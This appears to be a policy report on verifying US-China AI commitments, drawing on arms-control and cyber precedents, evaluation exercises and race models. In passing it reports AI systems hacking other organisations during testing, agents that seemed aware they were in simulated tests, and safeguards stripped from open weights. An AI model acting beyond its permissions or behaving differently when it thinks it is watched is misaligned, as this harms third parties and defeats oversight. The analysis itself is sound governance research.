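On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. The commitment did not cover ordinary espionage. They also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, to meet twice a year, and a hotline for problems that arose. Unlike the earlier exchanges, this was a promise of restraint, and it did not require either side to report regularly. The two governments disclosed information by requesting help with investigations and answering each other's requests.

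Neither government could inspect the other's hacking operations, but victims and security companies could look for traces of break-ins. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by 72 groups it linked to China had fallen by about 90% in two years. A measured change this large is rare for a non-binding arrangement.

The understanding cannot account for the whole decline, because much of it came before the agreement. FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, and saw the steepest drop in the summer before the announcement. Washington had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and in August 2015 American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions. That threat could have led China both to reduce its hacking and to agree to the understanding. Xi was also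 reorganising the armed forces and punishing corruption, which would have made it harder for military hackers to work for companies on the side.

FireEye also counted only the break-ins it detected, so its figure would have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding, even if they stole just as much. There were signs of this as work moved from military units that were easy to detect to more skilful groups connected with China's Ministry of State Security. Another security company, CrowdStrike, said that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to enter the networks of seven American companies within about three weeks of the announcement. Those attempts did not prove that China had broken its commitment, because a government needs time to rein in its hackers and not every intrusion is for commercial gain.

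Any restraint was temporary. The ministers met three times before Obama left office, and a broader dialogue that replaced theirs in 2017 soon lapsed. In late 2018, during a trade war, a senior official at the National Security Agency said that China was violating the understanding. American prosecutors then charged two Chinese hackers over a campaign against more than 45 technology companies. China denied the accusations. The promise seems to have held best while China expected to be punished for breaking it, and tariffs weakened that incentive because China was already being punished for other reasons.

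### Cause or coincidence

The biological returns and the arms register moved in opposite directions. They should have risen and fallen together if states reported to each other mainly out of trust.

| Year | Biological returns | Reports to the arms register |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 | Register did not exist |
| Around 2002 | Fewer than half of members | More than 120 |
| 2023 | 105 or 106, depending on the source | 74 |
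| 2024 | 113 | 65 |

Relations among the major powers worsened over the past decade, so neither trust nor the lack of it easily explains both trends. Administrative help better explains the biological returns. Since 2022 the support unit has held 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 member states, and in 2024 it opened a new online system. The number of members that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. A small country's first return after a training course shows that it can fill in the form, which is welcome but is little indication of whether its rivals trust it. Participant counts are therefore poor evidence that an exchange builds confidence.

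Shearer and colleagues call the biological returns a promising tool but find no meaningful effect on confidence that states are complying. They blame low participation, doubts about accuracy, restricted access and a lack of analysis. Confidence is hard to measure, so they could have missed a small effect. But the Soviet case suggests that fixing all four problems would not be enough, because more readers would have helped only if some of them had a way to find out what Biopreparat was really doing.

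Fujimoto and Benz are more favourable, describing confidence-building measures as a critical tool of the Cold War and arguing that arms control as a whole reduced the risk of catastrophe. However, their best examples are treaties with limits and physical measurements, which only indirectly support the case for voluntary notices. Kydd's account of the end of the Cold War has a similar implication, since the Soviet concessions that reassured the West, such as troop cuts, involved real sacrifice. A state gives up little by comparison when it announces an exercise, although it gives up more when it agrees to inspections.

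The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), an interim report, is the most positive about modest measures. The board calls them indispensable and finds that crisis channels and notices of missile launches still reduce the risk of miscalculation, and that practical, informal steps can work even when states have no wider political agreement. It also found that measures tend to lose participants when they stand alone and to weaken when the agreements around them collapse. It now considers transparency alone insufficient to hold states to account. These are the judgements of experienced officials and scholars, not the results of a test, but they fit the European record. The Stockholm rules worked best alongside nuclear and conventional arms talks, and worst after Russia and the West had abandoned most of the resulting agreements.

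On this evidence, voluntary exchange rarely creates goodwill, but it can use existing goodwill while it lasts by turning a leader's change of policy into routines for soldiers and officials to carry out. The Minsk inspection was an example, and the biological returns never had an equivalent.

### Which conditions frontier AI shares

Four conditions distinguish the more successful exchanges from the others.

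| Condition | European exercises after 1986 | Biological returns | Arms register | 2015 cyber understanding | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can observe the activity | Yes | Rarely | Often | Partly | Rarely |
| Both sides give something comparable | Yes | On paper | Unevenly | On paper | Hardly |
| Inspections followed | Yes | No | No | No | Not so far |
| Leaders paid attention | Yes, in the late 1980s | Seldom | At the start | Yes, in 2015 | Yes |

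Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since the Stockholm measures met all of them. But observability is probably the most important, because the other three are worth less without it. Rivals can count each other's tanks, but they cannot see from outside what an AI model can do. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector, so there is no measurement that experts on both sides would accept as proof.

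Disclosure on frontier AI also lacks reciprocity. Chinese developers cannot join the Hiroshima framework, and neither government reports on its own use of AI. The arms register is a discouraging precedent, because states grew used to disclosing the arms they sold to others but seldom disclosed those they built for themselves. The most sensitive AI models are also those that a developer or government keeps for its own use.

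High-level attention is the condition AI clearly meets, given how often Trump and Xi discussed it in 2026. This makes the 2015 understanding the closest precedent. It too began with two presidents, a spoken commitment and a plan for regular meetings, and it faded when relations worsened and the officials changed. The AI case is harder in one important respect, because the United States had a specific punishment ready in 2015, whereas neither government has announced what it would do if the other ignored the Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

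Incidents are a partial exception to the problem of observability, because the victim of a break-in can compare a warning with the traces in its own network. This makes such a warning more like a notice of a military exercise than a biological return. But it would depend on facts held by private companies, whereas the exchanges in Europe depended only on governments and their armies.

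## What can be checked without a verification treaty

Outsiders can check some claims about AI even though no government has agreed to let a rival inspect its AI laboratories. They can test released models, look for data centres in satellite images, follow the trade in chips and listen to people who work for developers. A rival can learn far more in these ways about released models and data centres than about what a developer does before releasing a model.

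### Testing models from outside

Anyone who can use a released model can ask it dangerous questions and see what it answers. The US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), worked with the company Scale AI on 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and they usually answered even when they identified a question as risky.

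A result like this shows what a user can get out of a model, but not what its developer knew. The developer may have found the weakness and released the model anyway, or may never have looked. A refusal is also ambiguous, because it may come from a filter around the model that a determined user could get past. Some models are unavailable to most testers. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* notes that Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners.

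Testers learn more when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. They can then run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and repeat a test on the same version. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models had trailed by six to ten months. But testers cannot tell from the weights how the developer trained the model, or whether it has kept a better one for itself.

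Most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, so the US government can examine Chinese models more closely than the Chinese government can examine American ones. This partly offsets the imbalance in the Hiroshima reports, which describe American laboratories but no Chinese ones.

### Finding data centres and chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) rates ways of finding AI chips in another country. The paper is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It measures a cluster's computing power by the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The times shown here are how long a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take at the speed the paper assumes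 for an H100.

| H100s or equivalent | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Satellite images | Power data | Chip sales records | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 4 months | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 3 years | Somewhat useful | Little use | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 32 years | Little use | Little use | Very useful | Very useful |

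A secret project to train a model of that size would therefore probably need a site that satellites can see. It would also need transmission lines that are hard to hide, since 100,000 H100s at 700 watts each draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Aluminium smelters need similar lines, however, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit smelters to check that nobody has converted them into data centres.

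Satellite images cannot show what the chips in a data center are doing. A company with 100,000 H100s could train such a model in under two weeks and serve customers for the rest of the year, and the building would look much the same throughout.

The high ratings for sales records depend on countries opening those records to one another. Without an agreement, American officials can see much of what Nvidia sells but far less of what Huawei sells inside China. Official records also omit smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the lower figure would be enough for the 12-day training run if one organisation had collected them all. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adds that a government might make its companies falsify their records. Aarne and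 Petrie also think it would be very hard to prove that a country has no secret government data centres.

### Insiders, auditors and spies

A whistleblower can reveal things that no camera can, such as a test that managers told staff to skip. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers highly because even a secretive state project employs many people. In the Soviet Union, for example, a defector exposed a biological weapons programme that official reports had concealed for years.

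But nobody can arrange for a whistleblower to come forward, and the risks of speaking out differ greatly between countries. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he could warn publicly that AI developers believed their work might kill everyone (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A Chinese engineer who gave the US government evidence about a state project would probably risk prison. Scher and colleagues propose asylum for such people. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both US parties might support legal protection for AI whistleblowers.

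Outside auditors have the best view of a developer's procedures, if the developer gives them access. They can read test logs, interview staff and repeat a test on an unreleased model. A foreign government would still have to trust the auditor, who may depend on the developer for access and payment. The government would also see only part of the evidence. Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material on biological and chemical weapons, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A reader could learn that a biology test took place but be unable to judge the quality of its questions.

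A state can also use its own spies. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to watch for unexplained new buildings, companies that might be fronts for a secret project, and AI researchers who suddenly change their habits. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing. Scher and colleagues concede that spies may fail to get inside military facilities. If spies do find evidence, a government that publishes it may expose its source.

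### What stays hidden

Outsiders can see little of a developer's unreleased models, training methods or internal use of its own AI. These matter because a model can do harm before its release. Taylor (2026) points out in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their systems had hacked other organisations during testing. Nobody could have discovered those incidents by querying the models on sale at the time.

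Taylor, who set up the US testing centre and now runs an AI company, contrasts these incidents with an OpenAI system's mathematical results, which came with proofs that others could check. There is no comparable proof that a model is safe. Taylor wants public, standardised tests built into the places where developers work. These would make results easier to compare, but only for models that developers chose to submit.

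A promise to shelve a dangerous model is especially hard to check. Barnett explains that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different machines, so a developer that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it.

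### The government institutes' joint tests

Government testing bodies have practised evaluating models together since 2024. Their network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and Britain is its coordinator.

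| Exercise | Who took part | Models | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore ran the tests, with advice from other members | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK led; others, including the US, contributed | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking |
| July 2025 | Every member except the US is listed | Not named | AI agents' handling of fraud, private data and hacking |

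In the first exercise, the three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems and got different scores. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports a score of 89.9% for Singapore and 96.4% for the American institute. The teams shared their code, read through the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answers and how long it allowed those answers to be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

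Friendly institutes could find this error because they showed one another everything. Rival governments that got different scores might suspect deception and would hesitate to share transcripts on a sensitive subject.

The second exercise produced 6,000 translated prompts. Human reviewers disagreed with the automated graders in several languages, especially those with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether any model is safe or fit for release.

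The network published the results of the third exercise at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. In the fraud and privacy tests, a large closed model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and a smaller open one in about 23%. These figures are rough because the AI graders disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and some agents seemed to realise they were in a simulation. In the hacking tests, 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's showed signs of faults in the test machines, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

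A low score can also mislead if it reflects agents' lack of ability rather than good safeguards. The Canadian team thought the agents resisted some malicious instructions in Farsi only because they were not capable enough to carry them out, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A government that cited such a result as evidence of good safeguards would be wrong, even if it reported the score accurately.

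Seah and colleagues say that the purpose of the exercises was to learn how to test agents, not to rank models, and that the mistakes were useful for that purpose. The exercises did little to check what countries claim about their AI. None of them covered biology, and no two rival countries took part. Australia, not China, ran the extra tests in Mandarin in the second exercise. The United States and China could repeat the 2024 exercise on an open model and a public set of questions without revealing any secrets, and they would at least learn how much their methods differ.

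### Checking one claim

Suppose a government announces that its country tests every frontier model for biological misuse before release. A single model released without testing would disprove the claim, so to confirm it, a rival would need a complete list of models, proof that someone tested each one before release, and some idea of whether the tests were demanding.

| Check | What it could show | What it would leave open |
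|---|---|---|
| Testing released models | Whether a model helps with dangerous biology today | Whether anyone tested it before release |
| Studying published weights | What the model can do without its safeguards | When testing took place, and anything about closed models |
| Satellite images and power data | Sites large enough to train a frontier model | Which models came from them, and all testing |
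| Chip trade records | Which companies could have trained one | Smuggled chips, and all testing |
| Whistleblowers | That a company skipped or faked a test | Whether silence means that all is well |
| Outside audits | The date, method and result of each test the auditor reviews | Models the developer did not mention |
| A state's own intelligence | Possibly internal test reports or unlisted models | How much the spies missed |

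Most of these checks could catch a false claim more easily than they could confirm a true one. An audit comes closest to confirming a true claim. Suppose the list has 20 models, two of which were never tested. An auditor who examined five at random would have a 45% chance of picking at least one of the two, and one who examined ten would have a 76% chance. With so few models, an auditor could examine all 20, but it would be harder to know whether the list included every model.

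The United States could not currently back up in public a claim about how many of its models have gone through a biology test. Under an order that Trump signed in June 2026, companies may voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News reports that the testing framework is confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or reveal who took part. Even if every American model had been tested, outsiders could not confirm it.

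Rivals could see more in late 2024 than in August 2026. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published test results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, but only the American institute's biology results were published, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* confirms that the institutes had access before the release on 22 October. A rival could therefore have verified from two governments that the model was tested before release, but only four weeks after it came out. By August 2026 the American center, CAISSI, had stopped publishing its regular assessments, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*.

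Even a close ally like Britain can vouch for only some American models. Britain's institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic gave nobody outside the United States early access to Mythos 5.1. In September the White House reportedly asked both companies to keep other new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, a British minister announced in October that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements, but did not name all the models.

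### From exchanging locations to inspections

Two proposals from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would use voluntary exchanges to prepare for proper verification. Scher and colleagues set out one possible path in November 2025, though they call it a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They start tracking chips and researching methods of verification.
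2. They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. These cover each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not weights or algorithms. Each also tells the other before a very large training run.
3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify how chips are being used.
4. They put a formal agreement into force with other countries.

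Two later stages deal with making superintelligence safe and then building it.

Barnett's August 2026 proposal is less detailed. Governments would exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on what their most advanced AI can do. Barnett expects this to build the diplomatic basis for verification and to help each side judge when a rival is close to something dangerous. Barnett also co-wrote the 2025 proposal, so the two are not independent endorsements.

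Exchanging locations is the stronger half of the plan because each side can check the other's list. If China declared 30 large sites and American satellites found 33, Washington could ask about the other three. It could also ask about a site that supposedly held 100,000 H100s but had power lines for several times as many. Any later inspectors would start with a list that both sides had already argued over.

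Capability updates are harder to check. Suppose Beijing reported in March how well its best model did on an agreed test, and the developer published the weights in June. American testers could then repeat the test to check the report, as long as the developer had not altered the model in between. They could not do this for a model the developer never released, which may be the one they most want to know about.

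Information that reassures a rival can also make whoever discloses it more vulnerable. Scher and colleagues' final agreement would permit military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, so a list of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. Declaring the largest sites gives away less because they are already visible from space, but a government would have much more reason to hide a small military site.

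The inspections at the end of the path are also weakened by the need for unanimous approval from a council that the United States and China would initially run together. Either country could veto an inspection of itself, which no state could do under the Stockholm rules of 1986. The inspections would be faster and more frequent than those rules required, since a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

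### Groundwork or substitute

Supporters of voluntary steps argue that governments cannot build a verification system quickly because they first need lists of sites, people who know how to test models, and methods that both sides trust. The joint tests support this argument, since three friendly institutes needed several weeks to agree on a mathematics score. The promises that companies made in Seoul also preceded laws with similar requirements.

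The opposing worry is that voluntary steps reduce the pressure for binding rules. A leader who can point to a yearly exchange of reports has less need to accept inspectors, and a company that takes part in voluntary testing can argue that a law is unnecessary. Head Topics describes critics' concern that the US government has largely left AI companies to police themselves without explaining how it will monitor their voluntary promises. That concern is about domestic rules and does not show that voluntary exchanges between states have displaced a treaty. Even within the US, the alternative to voluntary testing may have been no testing, since Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier order for fear of slowing innovation.

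Wiblin thinks tighter export controls and a crackdown on smuggling would give the United States more leverage if it ever wanted an AI agreement with China. These measures would also make chip records more complete. But China already sees the existing controls as an attempt to hold it back, so tightening them could lead it to refuse the cooperation that an exchange of locations would need.

Delay could make every route harder. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In roughly one to four years at those rates, an ability that takes 100,000 chips to produce today would take 1,000, few enough for satellites to miss. Aarne and Petrie reply that whoever has the most computing power will probably still have the most capable models, so governments could keep watching the frontier even as older abilities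 spread. That would help governments know who is ahead, but it would not keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's hands.

Whether yearly reports lay the groundwork for negotiated limits may depend on what prompts governments to take that step. Scher and colleagues give no dates or conditions for it. Two governments could therefore keep exchanging reports indefinitely, as members of the Biological Weapons Convention have done since 1987.

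## How disagreement over the threat limits these arrangements

Governments disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, which danger deserves the most attention, and whether other governments mean what they say about the risks. A government that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely has little reason to restrain its AI development. One that worries about a different danger than its rival does will ask for information the rival never thought to collect. One that doubts its rival's sincerity may dismiss even an honest warning.

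### How likely a catastrophe is

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump replied the next day that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He later denied minimising the risks and said AI would do far more good than bad. By 26 September he was calling the warnings a hoax, like climate change and the investigation of his 2016 campaign, as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, by contrast, counts runaway AI among the existential threats to humanity, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026).

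Other Americans in influential positions disagree with Trump. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wants some safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but also wants to keep the American lead. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

Chinese leaders talk about human control more often than Trump does, but they don't seem to expect a disaster soon. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, attributes this partly to computing power. American developers worry that AI systems will soon improve themselves faster than people can follow. Chinese developers are also working on self-improving AI, but they have fewer chips and think that point is a long way off. Chan believes Chinese policymakers share this outlook, which would explain why they put more effort into securing supplies and spreading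 AI through the economy.

On 14 September Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, complained of "fear-mongering". *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) treats this as a rejection of the American debate about slowing down AI, but Guo may have been objecting to a warning about China. He was answering a question about an essay by Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, which also said that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations had warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, according to aisafetychina.

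A government can also take a catastrophe seriously while thinking it unlikely. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said in October 2023 that humanity might lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He hosted the Bletchley summit a week later.

### Which danger matters most

American officials have mostly warned of a Chinese lead in AI and of misuse by criminals or terrorists. Trump usually says that whoever wins AI wins. Bessent presented his protocol with China as a way to stop non-state groups, not to restrain governments, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The administration acted on similar fears in June, when it blocked foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models on national-security grounds, according to RedState's *Trump* (2026).

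China's security minister, Chen Yixin, also worries about who holds the technology, but counts the United States among the hostile actors. In a September essay, Chen wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking, endangering China's critical infrastructure. Chen also feared for the country's political and ideological security. Chan finds the same concern in China's domestic rules, which cover deepfakes of leaders, forbidden statements about Taiwan or Tiananmen, psychological dependence on chatbots, and anything that might start a mass movement.

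China also presents exclusion from AI as a danger. The foreign ministry's Mao Ning said in June that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). In July, Xi said the world must keep AI under human control, but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) explains as a reference to measures such as American chip controls. Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

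Many developing countries share the fear of exclusion. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that governance was also about ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand echoed Xi's proposals in Shanghai (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). This is weaker evidence than Modi's own words because it is Beijing's account of what its guests said.

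The EU has the longest list of threats, with the preamble to its AI Act covering weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, failures of control, discrimination and disinformation. Britain narrowed its focus in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and stressed weapons, cyberattacks and crime over bias, although the institute still studies loss of control.

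| Danger | Who has stressed it | What they would want from other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | Xi, Guterres, the EU | Tests of how models behave when they act alone, and a way to stop them |
| Misuse by non-state groups | Bessent, Britain | Secure storage of models and limits on who can use them |
| A rival's advantage | Trump, Chen | Evidence of how far the rival has got |
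| Exclusion from the technology | China, India, the Group of 77 | Chips, training and open models |

These requests can conflict. When a Chinese company publishes the weights of a powerful model, a government that fears exclusion gets something it wanted, but one that fears terrorists sees more danger. Such differences also affected the summits and the Geneva talks. The United States refused to sign the Paris text, and the United Kingdom wanted it to say more about security. China treated the Geneva talks partly as a way to steady its whole relationship with the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

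### What 44 documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of American and Chinese concerns. The researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. They read each document line by line in its original language and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method discussed. They then graded the overlap on each topic as "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was some agreement but also clear differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

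| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting interested groups |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, unexplainable decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, information disclosure, controls on inputs, liability, pilot schemes |

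The two governments agree most on ordinary product safety. Both want AI to work reliably and users to know what they are using. This agreement is useful for companies that sell abroad, but it barely covers catastrophic risks. Siddiqui and colleagues grade the overlap on information disclosure as weak, which is a bad sign for voluntary reporting. They don't explain the grade because they discuss only the topics with strong or moderate overlap.

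The moderate grade for dangerous capabilities covers several different levels of agreement. Both sides mentioned chemical and biological weapons. But a Chinese state-linked institute tested for hazardous chemicals as illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography, whereas American officials asked how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already learn elsewhere. Chinese authorities included AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in a draft safety standard but left them out of a later one. The researchers found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but far more discussion of this in American documents.

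These grades describe the spring of 2024. The American half depends heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch. The only American company documents came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the developers most likely to write about loss of control. Two researchers graded each overlap independently and discussed their disagreements, but the team did not calculate how consistently its members had sorted the passages. What officials and companies chose to write may also differ from what worries them. A repeat of the study today might find the American government's position on catastrophe closer to China's, because the American government now says less about it.

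### Whether the other side means it

Each side suspects that the other warns of danger to gain an advantage. Trump wrote on 14 September that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. After the Washington summit he said that people calling for brakes wanted to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". He seems to have meant American critics, not the Chinese government. But Kat Cammack, a Republican member of Congress, said that China's leaders were working to exploit Americans' fears of AI, according to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*.

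In China, Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. It had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wanted China to cooperate on slowing down while the United States kept restricting China's access to advanced chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation could look like on those terms. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) relayed a Global Times article in which experts went further, saying that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to stop are both trying to contain China. If both positions count as containment, no American policy could disprove these experts' suspicion.

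The two sides have explained the same talks in opposite ways. Bessent said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was getting the upper hand.

Both suspicions could be partly right, because they concern different proposals. If only American companies slowed down, China would catch up, but if both countries slowed down and the chip controls stayed, the American lead would last longer. Neither government would have reason to think a proposal fair unless it dealt with both problems.

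American chip policy, which Fudan University's analysts regard as the easiest test of both sides' sincerity, is easy to observe but doesn't show whether a government is sincere. An American government that feared superintelligence might refuse to sell chips because more computing power anywhere would increase the danger, but one that cared only about winning would refuse too. Limits on America's own companies would be better evidence, since a government that only wanted to win would be reluctant to impose them. Trump has ruled out slowing those companies down, so Beijing has little reason to think he is using fear of AI as a trick, although it may suspect Amodei of doing so.

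### When more trust would not help

In the earlier example, a government valued mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1, and restraint while its rival raced at 0. It held back if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same. Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 4. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is still worth 3p on average, but racing is now worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Racing is always better by 1, even when the government is certain that its rival will hold back.

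The disclosure that raised trust from 0.4 to 0.82 would therefore make no difference. Nor would inspectors help if the two governments chose only once. If they faced the same choice repeatedly and could see each other's moves, each might hold back for fear of starting a race that would leave both worse off. With these payoffs, fear of a race is enough to restrain them if each gives the next round at least a third as much weight as the present one. But a president who believes that whoever wins AI wins overall may not expect a next round, and so may give it less weight than that.

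The value of racing alone depends partly on how dangerous a government thinks it is. Suppose racing alone would be worth 4 if it were safe, and a catastrophe would reduce that value by 20. A 10% chance of catastrophe then lowers the expected value by 2, leaving the 2 used in the original example. If the rival's race would bring the same danger whatever the government did, the payoffs when the rival races can stay the same.

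| Perceived chance that racing ends in catastrophe | Value of racing alone | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | No level is enough |
| 5% | 3 | No level is enough |
| 7.5% | 2.5 | Above 0.67 |
| 10% | 2 | Above 0.50 |
| 20% | 0 | Above 0.25 |

A government that puts the chance at 5% will never hold back. Good evidence about its rival can persuade a government that puts it at 10% to hold back, and one that puts it at 20% would do so at the original trust level of 0.4 without such evidence. Disclosure about intentions is therefore useful only in part of this range. Evidence about the technology, such as a test in which a model escaped its developers' control, would matter more to a government at 5%.

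The table also shows why honesty isn't enough: a rival that sincerely believes the chance is 2% will race, and may say so openly. A government deciding whether to hold back therefore needs to know both how serious its rival thinks the danger is and whether that rival is telling the truth. The Korea Times similarly argues that the talks should aim to show each side what the other fears and what it is doing about it.

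### A race model built on the cost of losing control

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the cost of catastrophe the central variable in a model of two states developing superintelligence, one of which may have a lead. Each state chooses to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause, which carries no risk but slows it down. If the race ends safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs each state C, which can be greater than 1 because extinction would be worse than victory is good. The variable σ represents uncertainty about the technology. The higher it is, the less a lead determines who wins.

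A state will pause alongside a rival that also pauses if C is at least

W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × r − 1

where s is the 85% chance that a race ends safely, and r is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Pausing while the rival races requires a higher C. The formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states:

| Setting | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
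|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
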